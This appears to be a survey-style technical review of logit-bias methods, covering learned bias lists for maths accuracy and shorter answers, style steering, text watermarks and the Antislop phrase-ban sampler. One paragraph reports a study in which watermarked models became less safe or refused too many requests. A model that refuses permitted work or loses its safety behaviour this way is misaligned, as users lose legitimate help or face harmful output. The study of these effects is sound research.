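| GPQA | 45 | 22.20 ± 13.33 | 28.90 ± 13.33 | 3 |

Cohen and colleagues describe the gains as "small but consistent". All three are positive, but only the gain on MATH exceeds the uncertainty. The largest gain in percentage points is on GPQA, where it amounts to 13 right answers instead of 10. The intervals also leave out variation from the choice of training texts, since a new batch would produce a somewhat different list of biases.

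The list may have raised the MATH score partly by helping the model finish its replies cleanly, rather than by improving its calculations. The evaluation stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens, and the unaltered model's replies averaged 941, so a large share must have come close to the limit or reached it. If the checker could not extract an answer, it counted the reply as wrong.

To test whether 128,256 separate biases were necessary, Cohen and colleagues grouped tokens with similar spellings or meanings into 32 clusters and gave each cluster one shared bias. The result stayed close to the unaltered model, which suggests that the useful signal is specific to individual tokens.

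They also compared the list with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the network, which here contained about ten million numbers. They trained these matrices by reinforcement learning with the same right-or-wrong check. LoRA did better overall, though on GPQA it led by only one question, with 14 right answers to 13.

The number of trained values doesn't explain LoRA's advantage. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one vector for each layer and left all the original weights unchanged. On a model with 8 billion parameters, this added about 0.0016%, or roughly 128,000 values, almost exactly as many as the fixed list has for Llama. Yet it matched the accuracy of models in which they trained all the weights. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests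 that the fixed list is limited mainly by where it intervenes. Later layers combine a vector inside the network with information about the prefix, so the vector's effect on the logits can vary from step to step. A bias on the logits is added after all of that processing.

### Shorter answers

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues rewarded short texts with ln(T/length), where T is the length limit. The exponentiated reward is (T/length)^(1/τ). With τ at 1, a 100-token text counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token text, and with τ at 0.5, a hundred times as much. This reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. They considered accuracy only afterwards, when they tried many settings on validation questions and, among those with accuracy close to the unaltered model's, kept whichever gave the shortest answers.

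The table gives average reply lengths in tokens on the 5,000 MATH test problems.

| Model | Unaltered | Learned list | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 315.78 ± 4.72 | 299.32 ± 6.11 | 5.53 ± 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941.02 ± 6.98 | 864.24 ± 9.02 | 466.40 ± 6.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018.12 ± 1.57 | 1,017.61 ± 1.59 | 275.94 ± 6.23 |

The reductions for Gemma (5%) and Llama (8%) are well outside the uncertainty. Qwen's replies shortened by only half a token, which is not measurable, probably in large part because of the length limit. Its unaltered replies averaged six tokens below the maximum of 1,024, so nearly all of them must have reached it. If a list cut a reply from 3,000 tokens to 2,000, both versions would count as 1,024. The limit would also hinder learning, because texts of equal length earn equal rewards, leaving almost no variation to learn from.

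LoRA shortened replies far more on all three models, but it was trained with a different reward, which favored brevity only when the answer was right. Its replies on Gemma averaged 5.5 tokens, which leaves room for little more than the bare answer. For both methods, Cohen and colleagues report test lengths without the matching test accuracies, so we can't tell how much the shorter replies reduced accuracy on new questions.

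On the validation questions, lowering τ at first shortened Llama's replies with no loss of accuracy. Below a certain value, the model began to stop too early, and accuracy fell.

### What the learned lists promote and suppress

Because a bias works only relative to the other tokens, Cohen and colleagues had Llama write with the list applied and measured how much the list changed each token's log probability wherever that token appeared. With the accuracy list, 5,739 different tokens appeared. The list made 137 of them more likely on average and 5,602 less likely.

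The list most strongly promotes two tokens that end the reply, the end-of-text token and " Problem". " Problem" has this effect because the evaluation software ends a reply when the model starts to write a new problem. The list promotes "Answer", "final", "Compute", "Since" and small digits less strongly. It suppresses " Question", " Examples", " Explanation" and " Lesson", connectives such as "Moreover" and "Furthermore", first names, and fragments of web pages, among others. Many of the suppressed tokens appear when the model has drifted from solving the problem into imitating a textbook page or a forum.

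The list barely lowers any of these tokens directly. Its lowest bias is −0.00025, which would reduce a token's odds by only 0.025%. Yet the most suppressed token lost 3.36 in log probability on average, equivalent to dividing its probability by 29. A drop that large can come only from large positive biases on other tokens, which raise their probability at the expense of the rest. " Question" and " Lesson" may have lost probability mainly because they tend to appear where the reply could also have ended. If so, a few promoted tokens cause most of the list's effect, and the suppression of thousands of others is a by-product.

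The shortening list has the same structure, with 141 promoted tokens and 4,023 suppressed ones. Some near-identical pairs show what it rewards:

- It promotes a single line break and suppresses a double one, which starts a new paragraph.
- It promotes formulas within a line and suppresses formulas set on their own line.
- It promotes "Use" and suppresses "Using", which more often opens a derivation.

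It also suppresses " Explanation", " Approach" and, especially strongly, " Check". Checking uses tokens and usually comes after the model already has an answer, so a reward for brevity discourages it. But checking sometimes catches an error, and a fixed list suppresses it equally whether or not it is needed. Cohen and colleagues call this over-compression and name it as the method's main risk. Hand-written bans on reasoning words carry the same risk.

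Some entries have no sensible interpretation. The most promoted token in the shortening list is "Personal", probably a remnant of web pages in the training data, and the accuracy list promotes numbers such as 453 and 669. Cohen and colleagues note that such entries often do nothing, because the model gives these tokens almost no probability in a mathematical text. But in a reply about personal finance, the same list might well make the model write "Personal" where it doesn't belong.

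### A word list for programming problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a fixed list more simply in *LogitsCoder*. Their system writes out its reasoning about a programming problem before it writes the code. They collected reasoning from earlier runs of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, split it by whether the resulting program passed more than half of its tests, and compared how often each word appeared in the two groups. The list raises the logits of words more typical of the successful group, such as "verify", "cannot", "therefore" and "zeros", and lowers those of words more typical of the other group, such as "unique", "optimal", "dynamic" and "programming".

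The last two words may mark difficult tasks rather than bad reasoning, because dynamic programming is a standard technique for hard problems, and models fail more often on hard problems. If so, lowering their probability would discourage the right technique where it is needed. A plain comparison of frequencies cannot separate these explanations. Cohen and colleagues' estimator is less prone to this confusion because it divides by a token's probability at each prefix, which stops a token from gaining credit merely by being common in easy problems.

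The full LogitsCoder system solved 38 of 100 introductory problems from the APPS collection, against 18 for the model answering directly, and 14 of 43 advanced problems from the CodeContest collection, against 6. But the system also writes several lines of reasoning, selects or merges them, and runs code up to 20 times to get feedback. Rival methods that were also allowed 20 runs came much closer to its scores, and the best of them solved 13 of the advanced problems. Chen and colleagues ran every method at least three times and reported its best result, which leaves more room for luck.

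The relevant test therefore added the word list to a basic version of the system, without selecting or merging lines of reasoning. Performance improved on both collections, and simplified weights also helped. The CodeContest result is partly circular because the word statistics came from the same problems. APPS provides better evidence because its problems were not used to build the list. There is no comparison with a list of random or shuffled biases.

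Dufour and colleagues drew 1,000 lists of biases at random for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tried each on 200 questions with known answers. They kept the best 50 lists and had the 50 resulting versions of the model vote on new questions. On problems from MATH, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3%. Most of the gain came from variety and voting, since ordinary sampling from the unaltered model, also with a vote, reached 77.7%. The remaining difference of 3.6 percentage points is small enough to be chance. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, ordinary sampling did slightly better than the random lists.

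Random lists can also raise a score in an unhelpful way. On a task of classifying chemical reactions, Dufour and colleagues' method raised the score from 28.6% to 42.7%, largely because the model named the most common class more often. A fixed list is well suited to producing that kind of shift, which doesn't depend on the question.

LogitsCoder also benefits from variety, since it writes several lines of reasoning and uses test results to choose among them. Any change that made those lines differ might therefore have improved the full system. The evaluation of the basic version avoids part of this problem, but without a comparison to a random list of words, it cannot show that these particular words caused the improvement.

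The evidence that the choice of tokens matters is better for writing style. An and colleagues score each token by how much more often it appears in texts of the desired kind, such as those written for elementary readers. At each step, they add a bias to the highest-scoring tokens among those the model already considers likely. Their experiments with altered score tables indicate that the gains came from the scores themselves, not from disturbing the logits in general. With Llama 3.1 8B, a judging model placed 84.5% of the rewritten texts at the requested reading level, compared with 37.1% when they asked for that level in the prompt. Prompting was a weak baseline because this version of the model had not been trained to follow instructions. The token scores are fixed, as in the other lists, but the tokens that receive a bias depend on which ones the model considers likely after a given prefix.

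## How large can a bias be before the text falls apart?

There is no single safe limit, because the effect of a bias depends largely on which tokens receive it and how concentrated the model's probabilities already were. In the experiments that follow, adding 1.5 to 2 to the scores of about half the available tokens usually left text fluent, while adding up to 16 to a handful of tokens reduced it to two words repeated over and over. Fluent text can also contain new mistakes, so a bias can make text worse before it makes it unreadable.

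### Imitating *Don Quixote*

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried to make TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open-weight model, write like three bodies of text: *Don Quixote*, news headlines and abstracts of scientific papers. For each one he counted n-grams, which are runs of n tokens, up to a length of three. The counts give three probabilities for a token. P₁ is its share of all tokens in the source text, P₂ is how often it follows the previous token there, and P₃ is how often it follows the previous two. At each step the method computes

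new logit = logit + λ × (0.1 × ln P₁ + 0.3 × ln P₂ + 0.6 × ln P₃)

where λ is the strength. It changes a token's logit only if the token appears in the tables for the current context, and each table keeps at most 512 tokens per context.

Ahmed tried 14 strengths from 0 to 1 on 20 prompts covering stories, dialogue, exposition and technical writing. The model wrote 256 tokens for each with greedy decoding. He scored every text on base perplexity, which is TinyLlama's own perplexity and measures fluency, and on style perplexity, which comes from the n-gram tables and is lower for text closer to the source.

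A strength of 0.1 for *Don Quixote* was the only setting that improved both scores, lowering average base perplexity from 43.4 to 21.1 and style perplexity from 4,751 to 3,578. Base perplexity exceeded 1,500 at 0.8 and was around 2,500 at 0.9 and 1.0. The results for headlines were worse. Many small strengths already gave perplexities of 900 to 1,700, and the largest gave 25,000 or more. For the abstracts, every strength from 0.15 up gave more than 6,000.

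These averages probably don't represent a typical text. Under greedy decoding, TinyLlama's unaltered output should usually have a low perplexity under the same model, and the one unaltered text that Ahmed prints has a base perplexity of only 1.9. If 19 of the 20 texts scored about 2, the last would need to score about 830 to bring the average to 43.4. A fall to about 384 in that one text would then be enough to produce the improvement at 0.1. This is an inference, because Ahmed doesn't give the scores for every prompt, but it is supported by the printed texts, which all continue the sentence "I still remember the moment when everything began to change".

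| Strength | Base perplexity | Style perplexity | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 784 | A coherent scene with a friend |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 646 | A coherent passage about a rose |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 393 | The same memories of rain, waves and sun, in a loop |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 2,632 | A film script that repeats "You're welcome" |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 5,078 | A film script in which a husband answers again and again |
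| 1.0 | 2.9 | 6,827 | A confused scene in which a mother chokes on water |

The looping text at strength 0.4 has the best score in both columns, because repetition lowers perplexity and its common words score well against the n-gram tables. Tuning the strength by these two scores on this prompt would have meant choosing useless text.

The loops also make the intervention's effect look smaller than it was. Ahmed used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that cannot exceed 1 bit, to measure how far the bias moved the next-token probabilities. Even at full strength, the average was at most 0.064 bits per step. But a model in a loop gives one token almost all the probability, so a bias barely changes the distribution. These steps lower the average, which can stay small even when a few changed tokens early on ruin the text.

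Ahmed compared logit bias with prompting and LoRA fine-tuning. Asking for the style of Cervantes in the prompt improved style perplexity on *Don Quixote* by 76.7%, against 24.7% for the best bias, and lowered base perplexity to 7.58. LoRA, which he tried only on headlines, improved style perplexity by 93.3%. It also cut base perplexity by 96.8%, to about 1.4, which is as low as for the loop in the table, so part of the gain may also come from repetition. LoRA still clearly did better than the bias on headlines, where no bias strength improved style at all.

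### Why more strength brought less style

Ahmed argues that a strong bias drives the model into a loop because n-grams take too little context into account. The bias promotes tokens that fit the last two words but not the passage. This is plausible, but the formula suggests a second cause that he does not discuss.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every term in the formula is zero or negative. The method adds these terms only to tokens in the tables, so it lowers the tokens that belong to the style relative to those that do not. The table shows this calculation for three invented tokens.

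| Token | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | Change at strength 0.1 | Change at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the source in this context | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.16 | −1.6 |
| Unusual but present | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.56 | −5.6 |
| In none of the tables | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The typical token becomes more likely relative to the unusual one, as intended. But at full strength, the typical token's odds against a token that Cervantes never used in that context fall by a factor of 4.8, and the unusual token's odds fall by a factor of about 270. A token is also penalized once for each table it appears in, up to three times.

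Smoothing makes this worse. Ahmed adds 0.001 to every count to avoid probabilities of zero. TinyLlama has 32,000 tokens, so this adds 32 to the total for each context. Suppose a pair of tokens occurs only once in the book. The token that follows it gets a P₃ of 1.001/33, or 0.03, even though no other token ever follows that pair. At full strength, this lowers the token's logit by 2.1.

Increasing the strength reduced the amount of the style's vocabulary in the text, whereas a method that promoted that vocabulary should have increased it. In the headline experiment, the share of tokens that were among the 5,000 most common in the headlines fell from 82.6% at a strength of 0 to 45.4% at 0.9. For *Don Quixote*, the share of adjacent token pairs that also occur in the book fell from 47.8% to as low as 14.1%. The film scripts are further evidence, since capitalised character names and "INT. KITCHEN"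 are not typical of Cervantes.

This explanation is inferred from the published formula, which may differ from the program Ahmed ran. He notes that loops also distort the overlap figures. Style perplexity did improve up to 0.4 on the printed prompt, perhaps because common words became more likely relative to rarer ones within the tables. Giving absent tokens their smoothed probability, instead of leaving them alone, would be a simple test of the explanation. In the example of the pair that occurs once, an absent token would then fall by 6.2, and the token from the book would lead it by 4.1. If the method still collapsed, the shortage of context would be the better explanation.

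### Favouring half of the plausible tokens

An and colleagues avoid both problems in SWAI, the method behind the reading-level results above. Each token's score is fixed in advance:

score = (log-odds in the desired texts − log-odds in the others) / standard error

The standard error is roughly the square root of [1/(count in the desired texts) + 1/(count in the others)], and it keeps rare tokens from getting extreme scores. Suppose the two collections are the same size and a token is twice as common in the desired texts. It scores about 5.7 with counts of 200 and 100, but only about 0.6 with counts of 2 and 1. The highest-scoring token is " people" (13.7) for elementary reading level and " being" (6.9) for advanced level.

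At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, ranks them by this score and adds the same bias to the top 50. A bias of 1.5 therefore changes the relative odds of any two tokens by at most a factor of 4.5. If the 50 biased tokens together held half the probability, their share rises to 82%.

Restricting the bias to 100 candidates keeps it away from the long tail, but less strictly than a plausibility constraint would, because 99 of the 100 may be poor when the model is almost certain. Keeping the bias small is then the main protection against poor tokens. A favoured group with 0.5% of the probability rises to only 2.2% with a bias of 1.5, but to 5.8% with a bias of 2.5.

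An and colleagues varied the bias from 1.0 to 2.5 on the reading-level task with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy, as scored by the judging model, rose from 64.67% at 1.0 to a peak of 84.5% at 1.5, the figure reported earlier, and was lower at larger values. They report no perplexity for this sweep, so it is unclear whether the text deteriorated as accuracy fell. Their decoding settings also included a penalty on repeated n-grams, which would have suppressed the kind of loops Ahmed saw.

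On the politeness task, at the chosen strength, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 77.2%, but its perplexity also rose, from 18.58 to 25.92. On a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 79.2% and perplexity fell from 38.81 to 31.85. The results may differ because the larger model's requests were smoother to begin with, so the bias could damage them more. The most strongly polite tokens include "Thanks", "Hi" and " please", and in replies of at most 50 tokens, a single misplaced greeting can raise perplexity noticeably.

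The bias can also make a text less coherent while leaving it fluent. An and colleagues print an elementary-level text about the Amazon and mark the words that ranked first only because of the bias, including "forest", "other" and "also". The text says that rainforests do not exist only in Africa, then adds, "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." A base model without instruction training might write this even without the bias, so the bias may not be the cause. Each word in the sentence is plausible in its position, but the candidate set cannot ensure that the text as a whole makes sense.

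### A higher score for unreadable text

An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, adapted the method to diffusion language models, which fill in many blanks at once. They dropped the candidate set and made the bias proportional to the score:

bias = λ × score, with scores limited to between −8 and 8

An and Han add this bias to the whole vocabulary at every blank in the current block, in every round of filling in. At the strengths they chose, 0.7 for the model LLaDA-8B and 0.5 for Dream-7B, the largest possible biases are 5.6 and 4. Both exceed SWAI's 1.5, but only a few tokens come near them. For the class "elementary", 23 tokens score above 5. For "intermediate", none does, and the highest score of 3.1 gives a bias of 2.2 at a strength of 0.7. The same strength setting therefore produces much smaller biases for some targets than for others, and An and Han found the targets with few distinctive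 tokens harder to reach.

The bias also changes the order in which the model writes. After each round, the model keeps the tokens with the highest confidence and leaves the other positions blank until later rounds. A bias raises the confidence of favoured tokens, so the model tends to keep them early and fit the rest of the text around them.

The table compares the method with asking for the style in the prompt. The perplexities come from a Llama 2 model and are not comparable with those for SWAI.

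| Model and task | Accuracy, prompt (%) | Accuracy, bias (%) | Perplexity, prompt | Perplexity, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, reading level | 34.9 | 56.5 | 40.26 | 43.10 |
| Dream-7B, reading level | 30.5 | 65.5 | 92.37 | 47.43 |
| LLaDA-8B, politeness | 63.2 | 64.0 | 44.82 | 44.02 |
| Dream-7B, politeness | 52.6 | 60.5 | 49.20 | 44.61 |

At these strengths the bias raised accuracy in every row and raised perplexity in only one. An and Han then varied the strength on the politeness task. Accuracy kept rising with strength, but the text became incoherent beyond the chosen strengths. At a strength of 2.0, where the largest bias is 16, the model had to rewrite a question about whether a date referred to the arcade or the Wii version of a game. Its polite version contained "for you please" and then repeated "for you" over and over.

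The choice of words follows from the bias. In SWAI's table for politeness, " for", " you" and " please" all score above 8. If their scores are similar for these models, which use other tokenizers, each token would receive the full bias of 16, which would multiply its odds by about nine million. The model's own probabilities would then affect little beyond which of the favoured tokens comes next.

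Accuracy could keep rising because An and Han told the judging model to assess politeness independently of grammar and fluency where possible, and not to treat awkward wording as a sign of rudeness. That is sensible for measuring tone alone, but it means that accuracy can't be used to detect when the text becomes incoherent. They set the strength for each model by looking for the largest value that still produced coherent text. Even at those strengths, the text may have been corrupted or repetitive, since they asked their human annotators to ignore such problems when judging reading level.

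### Watermarks: a bias on a random half of the vocabulary

Watermarking offers much more evidence about strength, because researchers have tested it on many models and tasks. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text that lets a program recognise it later as machine-written. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme that later work usually calls KGW, and it is a logit bias in the plainest sense. At each step:

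1. The program computes a number from the previous token and uses it to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model samples its next token as usual.

Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text should be about half green. A count of 129 or more in 200 tokens would happen by chance about three times in 100,000, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a count that high as proof of the watermark.

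"A Watermark for Large Language Models" first considers a stricter rule that bans red tokens, a random half of the vocabulary chosen at each step. The resulting watermark is easy to detect, but the rule fails when only one token makes sense. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", yet the rule would forbid it about half the time. Adding a finite bias δ to the logits of the other tokens avoids this because a near-certain token usually keeps its lead even when it is red.

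The damage therefore depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, a moderate δ, like any mild bias, changes almost nothing. When thousands of tokens are equally good, it changes the choice but does no harm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues place the damage between these extremes, where a few tokens compete and some are better than others. In the shopping bill example, both prices are the same colour half the time, and the bias changes nothing. In the other half, it favours the right price as often as the wrong one, but it can lower the right price's probability by more than it can raise it.

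The table shows these effects alongside the detection rates that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured for texts of about 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary on the green list. The other columns are calculations. The "Obama" column assumes a probability of 0.999 before the bias, with the remainder split evenly between the two lists.

| δ | KL divergence per token | "Obama" when it is red | Right price, on average | Watermarked texts detected |
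|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.68 | – |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.998 | 0.66 | 76.7% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.996 | 0.63 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 99.6% |

Raising δ from 1 to 2 makes the watermark much easier to detect, but raising it from 2 to 5 barely improves detection and begins to damage near-certain tokens. At δ = 10, the model would still choose "Obama" only 8% of the time when it is on the red list. In the shopping bill, most of the drop in the right price's probability has already occurred at δ = 2, and even an unlimited bias would lower that probability only to 0.59. A watermark can therefore harm uncertain decisions well before it produces visible nonsense.

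The KL column uses a formula from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary and g is the probability of choosing a green token after the bias, then

KL divergence = δ × g − ln(1 + γ × (e^δ − 1))

The result rises with δ but never exceeds −ln γ, which is 0.69 when half the vocabulary is green. Even an enormous bias therefore does limited damage if the green tokens have a total probability of about γ before the bias, as the formula assumes. That assumption holds only when the model spreads its probability widely. If "Obama" is red, the green tokens have a total probability of 0.0005, and the limit is 7.6 instead of 0.69.

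Real text lies somewhere between the two. The formula predicts that 88% of tokens will be green at δ = 2, or 176 out of 200. Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5 on average, because at many steps one token was already so probable that the bias made little difference. Wang and colleagues found that predicted and observed green rates rise together in a nearly straight line, but their test lets the slope of that line vary, so it would not detect a consistent overestimate.

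Wouters (2023) points out in *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* that sparing near-certain tokens is a heuristic argument for adding a constant, not a proof that a constant is the best choice. Adding a constant protects tokens that are almost sure to be right, but not correct tokens that are only somewhat more likely than the alternatives.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also plotted watermark strength against text quality. For each setting, they generated about 500 texts with OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model, and measured perplexity with a larger model from the same family. Stronger watermarks generally came with higher perplexity. This increase nearly disappeared when they used beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and continues the most promising ones. By keeping eight, the program could search for wording that was both green and likely. But beam search is designed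 to find likely text, so low perplexity is partly built into that result.

### What later tests of watermarks found

The 2023 scheme still appears to do only modest harm when measured by perplexity and standard benchmarks. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. On Qwen3-32B, perplexity rose from 10.55 to 12.15. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.2% on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and from 94.0% to 93.0% on GSM8K. The other model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, lost about one point on each benchmark.

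*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports similar figures for a watermark trained into the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so no bias is needed during generation. Perplexity rose by 0.9 to 1.9, and scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics stayed within about two points of the original model's.

A bias does more damage in other tasks. *BiMark* (2025) applied the 2023 scheme to older models built for summarising and translating, and the output in both tasks got clearly worse as δ increased. In these tasks the source text determines much of what the output must say, so there are fewer harmless alternatives for a bias to promote.

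Liu and colleagues also found a case in which accuracy fell sharply while perplexity barely changed. A variant called Unigram uses the same green list at every step, which makes it a fixed list of biases like those in the previous section, except that the tokens are chosen at random. On Qwen3-32B, it raised perplexity only from 10.55 to 10.66 and barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, but accuracy on AIME fell from 70.0% to 56.0%. The DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy fell slightly more. Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop, but it may occur because a fixed list can put the same useful digit or symbol at a disadvantage at every step of a long calculation, whereas the 2023 scheme changes which tokens are disadvantaged from step to step.

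*WaterSearch* (2025) describes a wider pattern in which watermarks appeared to have little effect in early tests based on perplexity, but later benchmarks showed noticeable losses. *MarkTune* (2025) warns that perplexity-based measures do not reliably predict how well a watermarked model will do on real tasks.

A bias can also make a model less safe. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma (2025) tested two kinds of watermark on several models. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others refused too many requests. Both effects remained after Verma accounted for the rise in perplexity. The first few tokens of a reply often determine whether the model refuses. The leading candidates for those tokens may be close enough in probability for a modest bias to change which one is chosen, although Verma's results do not establish this.

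The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested five watermarks, including the 2023 scheme, on 18 models that answered medical questions and explained their reasoning. It examined each watermark at the lowest strength that allowed at least 99% of watermarked answers to be detected with a 1% false-alarm rate, so the damage it found is roughly the least that a reliable watermark would cause. A judging model, checked against two physicians, looked for errors in the explanations.

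For most models, accuracy changed no more than would be expected by chance, but the explanations got worse. With a strong setting of SynthID, Google's watermark, the share of Phi-4-14B's answers that were correct but contained at least one flaw rose from 11.4% to 26.3%, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. SynthID favours tokens by running a random tournament among them, whereas the 2023 scheme adds a constant to their logits. Rieff and colleagues found that the main errors under both were invented terms and real terms used wrongly.

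Some watermarked answers mentioned "plutonium channels" where the unmarked ones had potassium channels, and a nonexistent antibiotic called "Naftifloxacin". Others misspelled the names of diseases and bacteria. Rare medical names may be prone to these errors because tokenizers split them into several pieces. Once a model has written the first piece of a drug's name, several endings may be plausible, and a bias toward the wrong one produces a realistic name for a drug that doesn't exist.

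Watermarking the reasoning that some models write before they answer also made their output up to 69% longer and led them to repeat the same points, a milder form of the loops at high strength. Across the models, perplexity rose steadily with the strength of the watermark, but it did not track the loss of accuracy or the flaws in the reasoning.

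## What goes wrong when words are banned outright?

A ban acts on tokens rather than words, so it can block unrelated words, and the model can still express the unwanted meaning with a synonym. Applying thousands of bans at once can make text unreadable. Banning words such as "wait" shortens the reasoning that some models write before they answer, but in several tests models then did worse on hard problems, especially models that had learned to reason by imitating other models.

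### Shared pieces and missing alternatives

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" to prevent this word also prevents every other word that starts with that token. Banning "atonic" instead spares most of those words, but it takes effect only after the model has written "cat", so the model has to finish the word some other way, perhaps with a misspelling. A filter that bans the last token only when the earlier ones precede it has the same problem.

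The damage also depends on how much probability the model gave to other tokens. When a ban removes a token with probability p, the software divides the other tokens' probabilities by 1 − p, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is −ln(1 − p). The divergence is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

In another example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the token "Tapestry" has a probability of 99%, and the next most likely token, "Mural", has 0.05%. Banning "Tapestry" outright raises "Mural" to only 5% and leaves the other 95% to tokens that are each less likely than "Mural".

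Truncation gives less protection than usual here. Min-p at 0.1 would normally discard every token with a probability below 0.099. If the software applies the ban first, as vLLM and llama.cpp do, "Mural" becomes the top token and the cut-off falls to a tenth of the probability of "Mural". A token that the unaltered model gave a probability of 0.00005 can then be sampled.

### Thousands of bans at once

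Paech and colleagues wanted to remove "slop", the words and phrases that language models overuse. They had Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B each write 2,000 responses to creative-writing prompts from Reddit, then compared how often each word and phrase appeared in the responses and in human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common in stories by Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, as in human text. They used Gemma to compare ways of suppressing slop.

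Paech and colleagues made lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. According to their published settings, half of the shortest list was single words and half was two-word and three-word phrases. They set the bias to −100 for the token bans. GPT-5 then rated 1,000 texts per condition on criteria including spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. The unaltered model scored 67.8 out of 100, and the model with 8,000 banned patterns scored 28. They describe severe repetition, spelling and grammar mistakes, and incoherence, and consider token bans unusable even with 2,000 patterns.

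Much of this damage probably comes from the phrases. A token ban has to block a phrase at its first token, even though the rest of the phrase might not have followed. Phrases that many models overuse include "took a deep breath", "one last time" and "something else entirely". Banning the first token of each would remove "took", "one" and "something" from the whole story. The number of bans therefore matters less than how common the banned tokens are, and the result for 8,000 patterns does not show that a few bans on rare words would do noticeable harm. Paech and colleagues call a list of that size overkill for most purposes.

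### Waiting for the whole phrase

Their alternative, the Antislop Sampler, lets the model write a banned phrase and then takes it back:

1. The software records each token the model writes, together with the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. It checks the text for banned patterns as the model writes.
3. When a complete pattern appears, it returns to the pattern's first token and deletes everything from there on.
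4. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
5. It applies min-p and draws a new token, and the model continues from there.
6. If the same token comes up again, the software lets the phrase stand at that position, which prevents an endless loop.

This procedure leaves "cat" available for other words because it applies the penalty only where the model has written "catatonic". The sampler can also remove constructions that have no fixed wording. In one test, it eliminated sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen model. A list of token biases could not do this without banning words such as "not".

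The penalty in step 4 is equivalent to a logit bias. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e^b, and ln(10) is about 2.3, so the factor 10^(−10s) corresponds to a bias of about −23s at temperature 1. The table shows its effect in the tapestry example.

| Strength s | Probability multiplied by | Equivalent logit bias | Likelihood of "Mural" relative to "Tapestry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 times |
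| 0.2 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.05 times |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 5 times |
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | −23 | 5 million times |

At a strength of 0.2, "Mural" is still below the min-p cut-off of 0.1, so the model writes "Tapestry" again and the essay stays on its subject. At 0.4, "Mural" would be the most likely choice. But in a wider test, Paech and colleagues found 0.4 to be the best compromise. It removed about 90% of the unwanted patterns from ordinary writing and still let the model use a phrase when the prompt explicitly asked for it.

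The sampler can remove all 8,000 patterns, and the writing score rose slightly above the unaltered model's. Biases of −23 and −100 are both practically bans, so the improvement over token bans comes mainly from applying the penalty in fewer places rather than from making it weaker.

The sampler slows generation. On a single H100 graphics processor, throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 times and 25 times as long. Each time the sampler goes back, it discards text it has already generated, and with a long list this can happen hundreds of times in one text. Paech and colleagues call the throughput figures worst-case values. The version they timed requests text in chunks and checks for patterns only after each chunk, so building the sampler into the engine should reduce the slowdown.

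They also fine-tune the model to avoid this drawback. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example with the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives, such as "Nadia" or "Freya" in place of "Elara". Training on these examples removed 83 to 92% of the banned patterns from Gemma's writing, and the writing score stayed between 67.3 and 68.9. The same method removed only 66% from the Llama model's writing, and training damaged that model more easily.

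None of these methods stops a model from producing substitutes for banned words. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which models produced slightly different spellings or closely related forms of the banned words. Their own procedure runs in rounds because new overused phrases emerge after it suppresses the first set.

### Bans in mid-word and in code

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models perform when they cannot use their most likely words. Whenever the model's most likely next token would start a new word, the program banned the top one, two, four or eight tokens, then banned nothing more until the word was complete. This is much harsher than an ordinary fixed ban list because it affects almost every word and always removes the most likely option.

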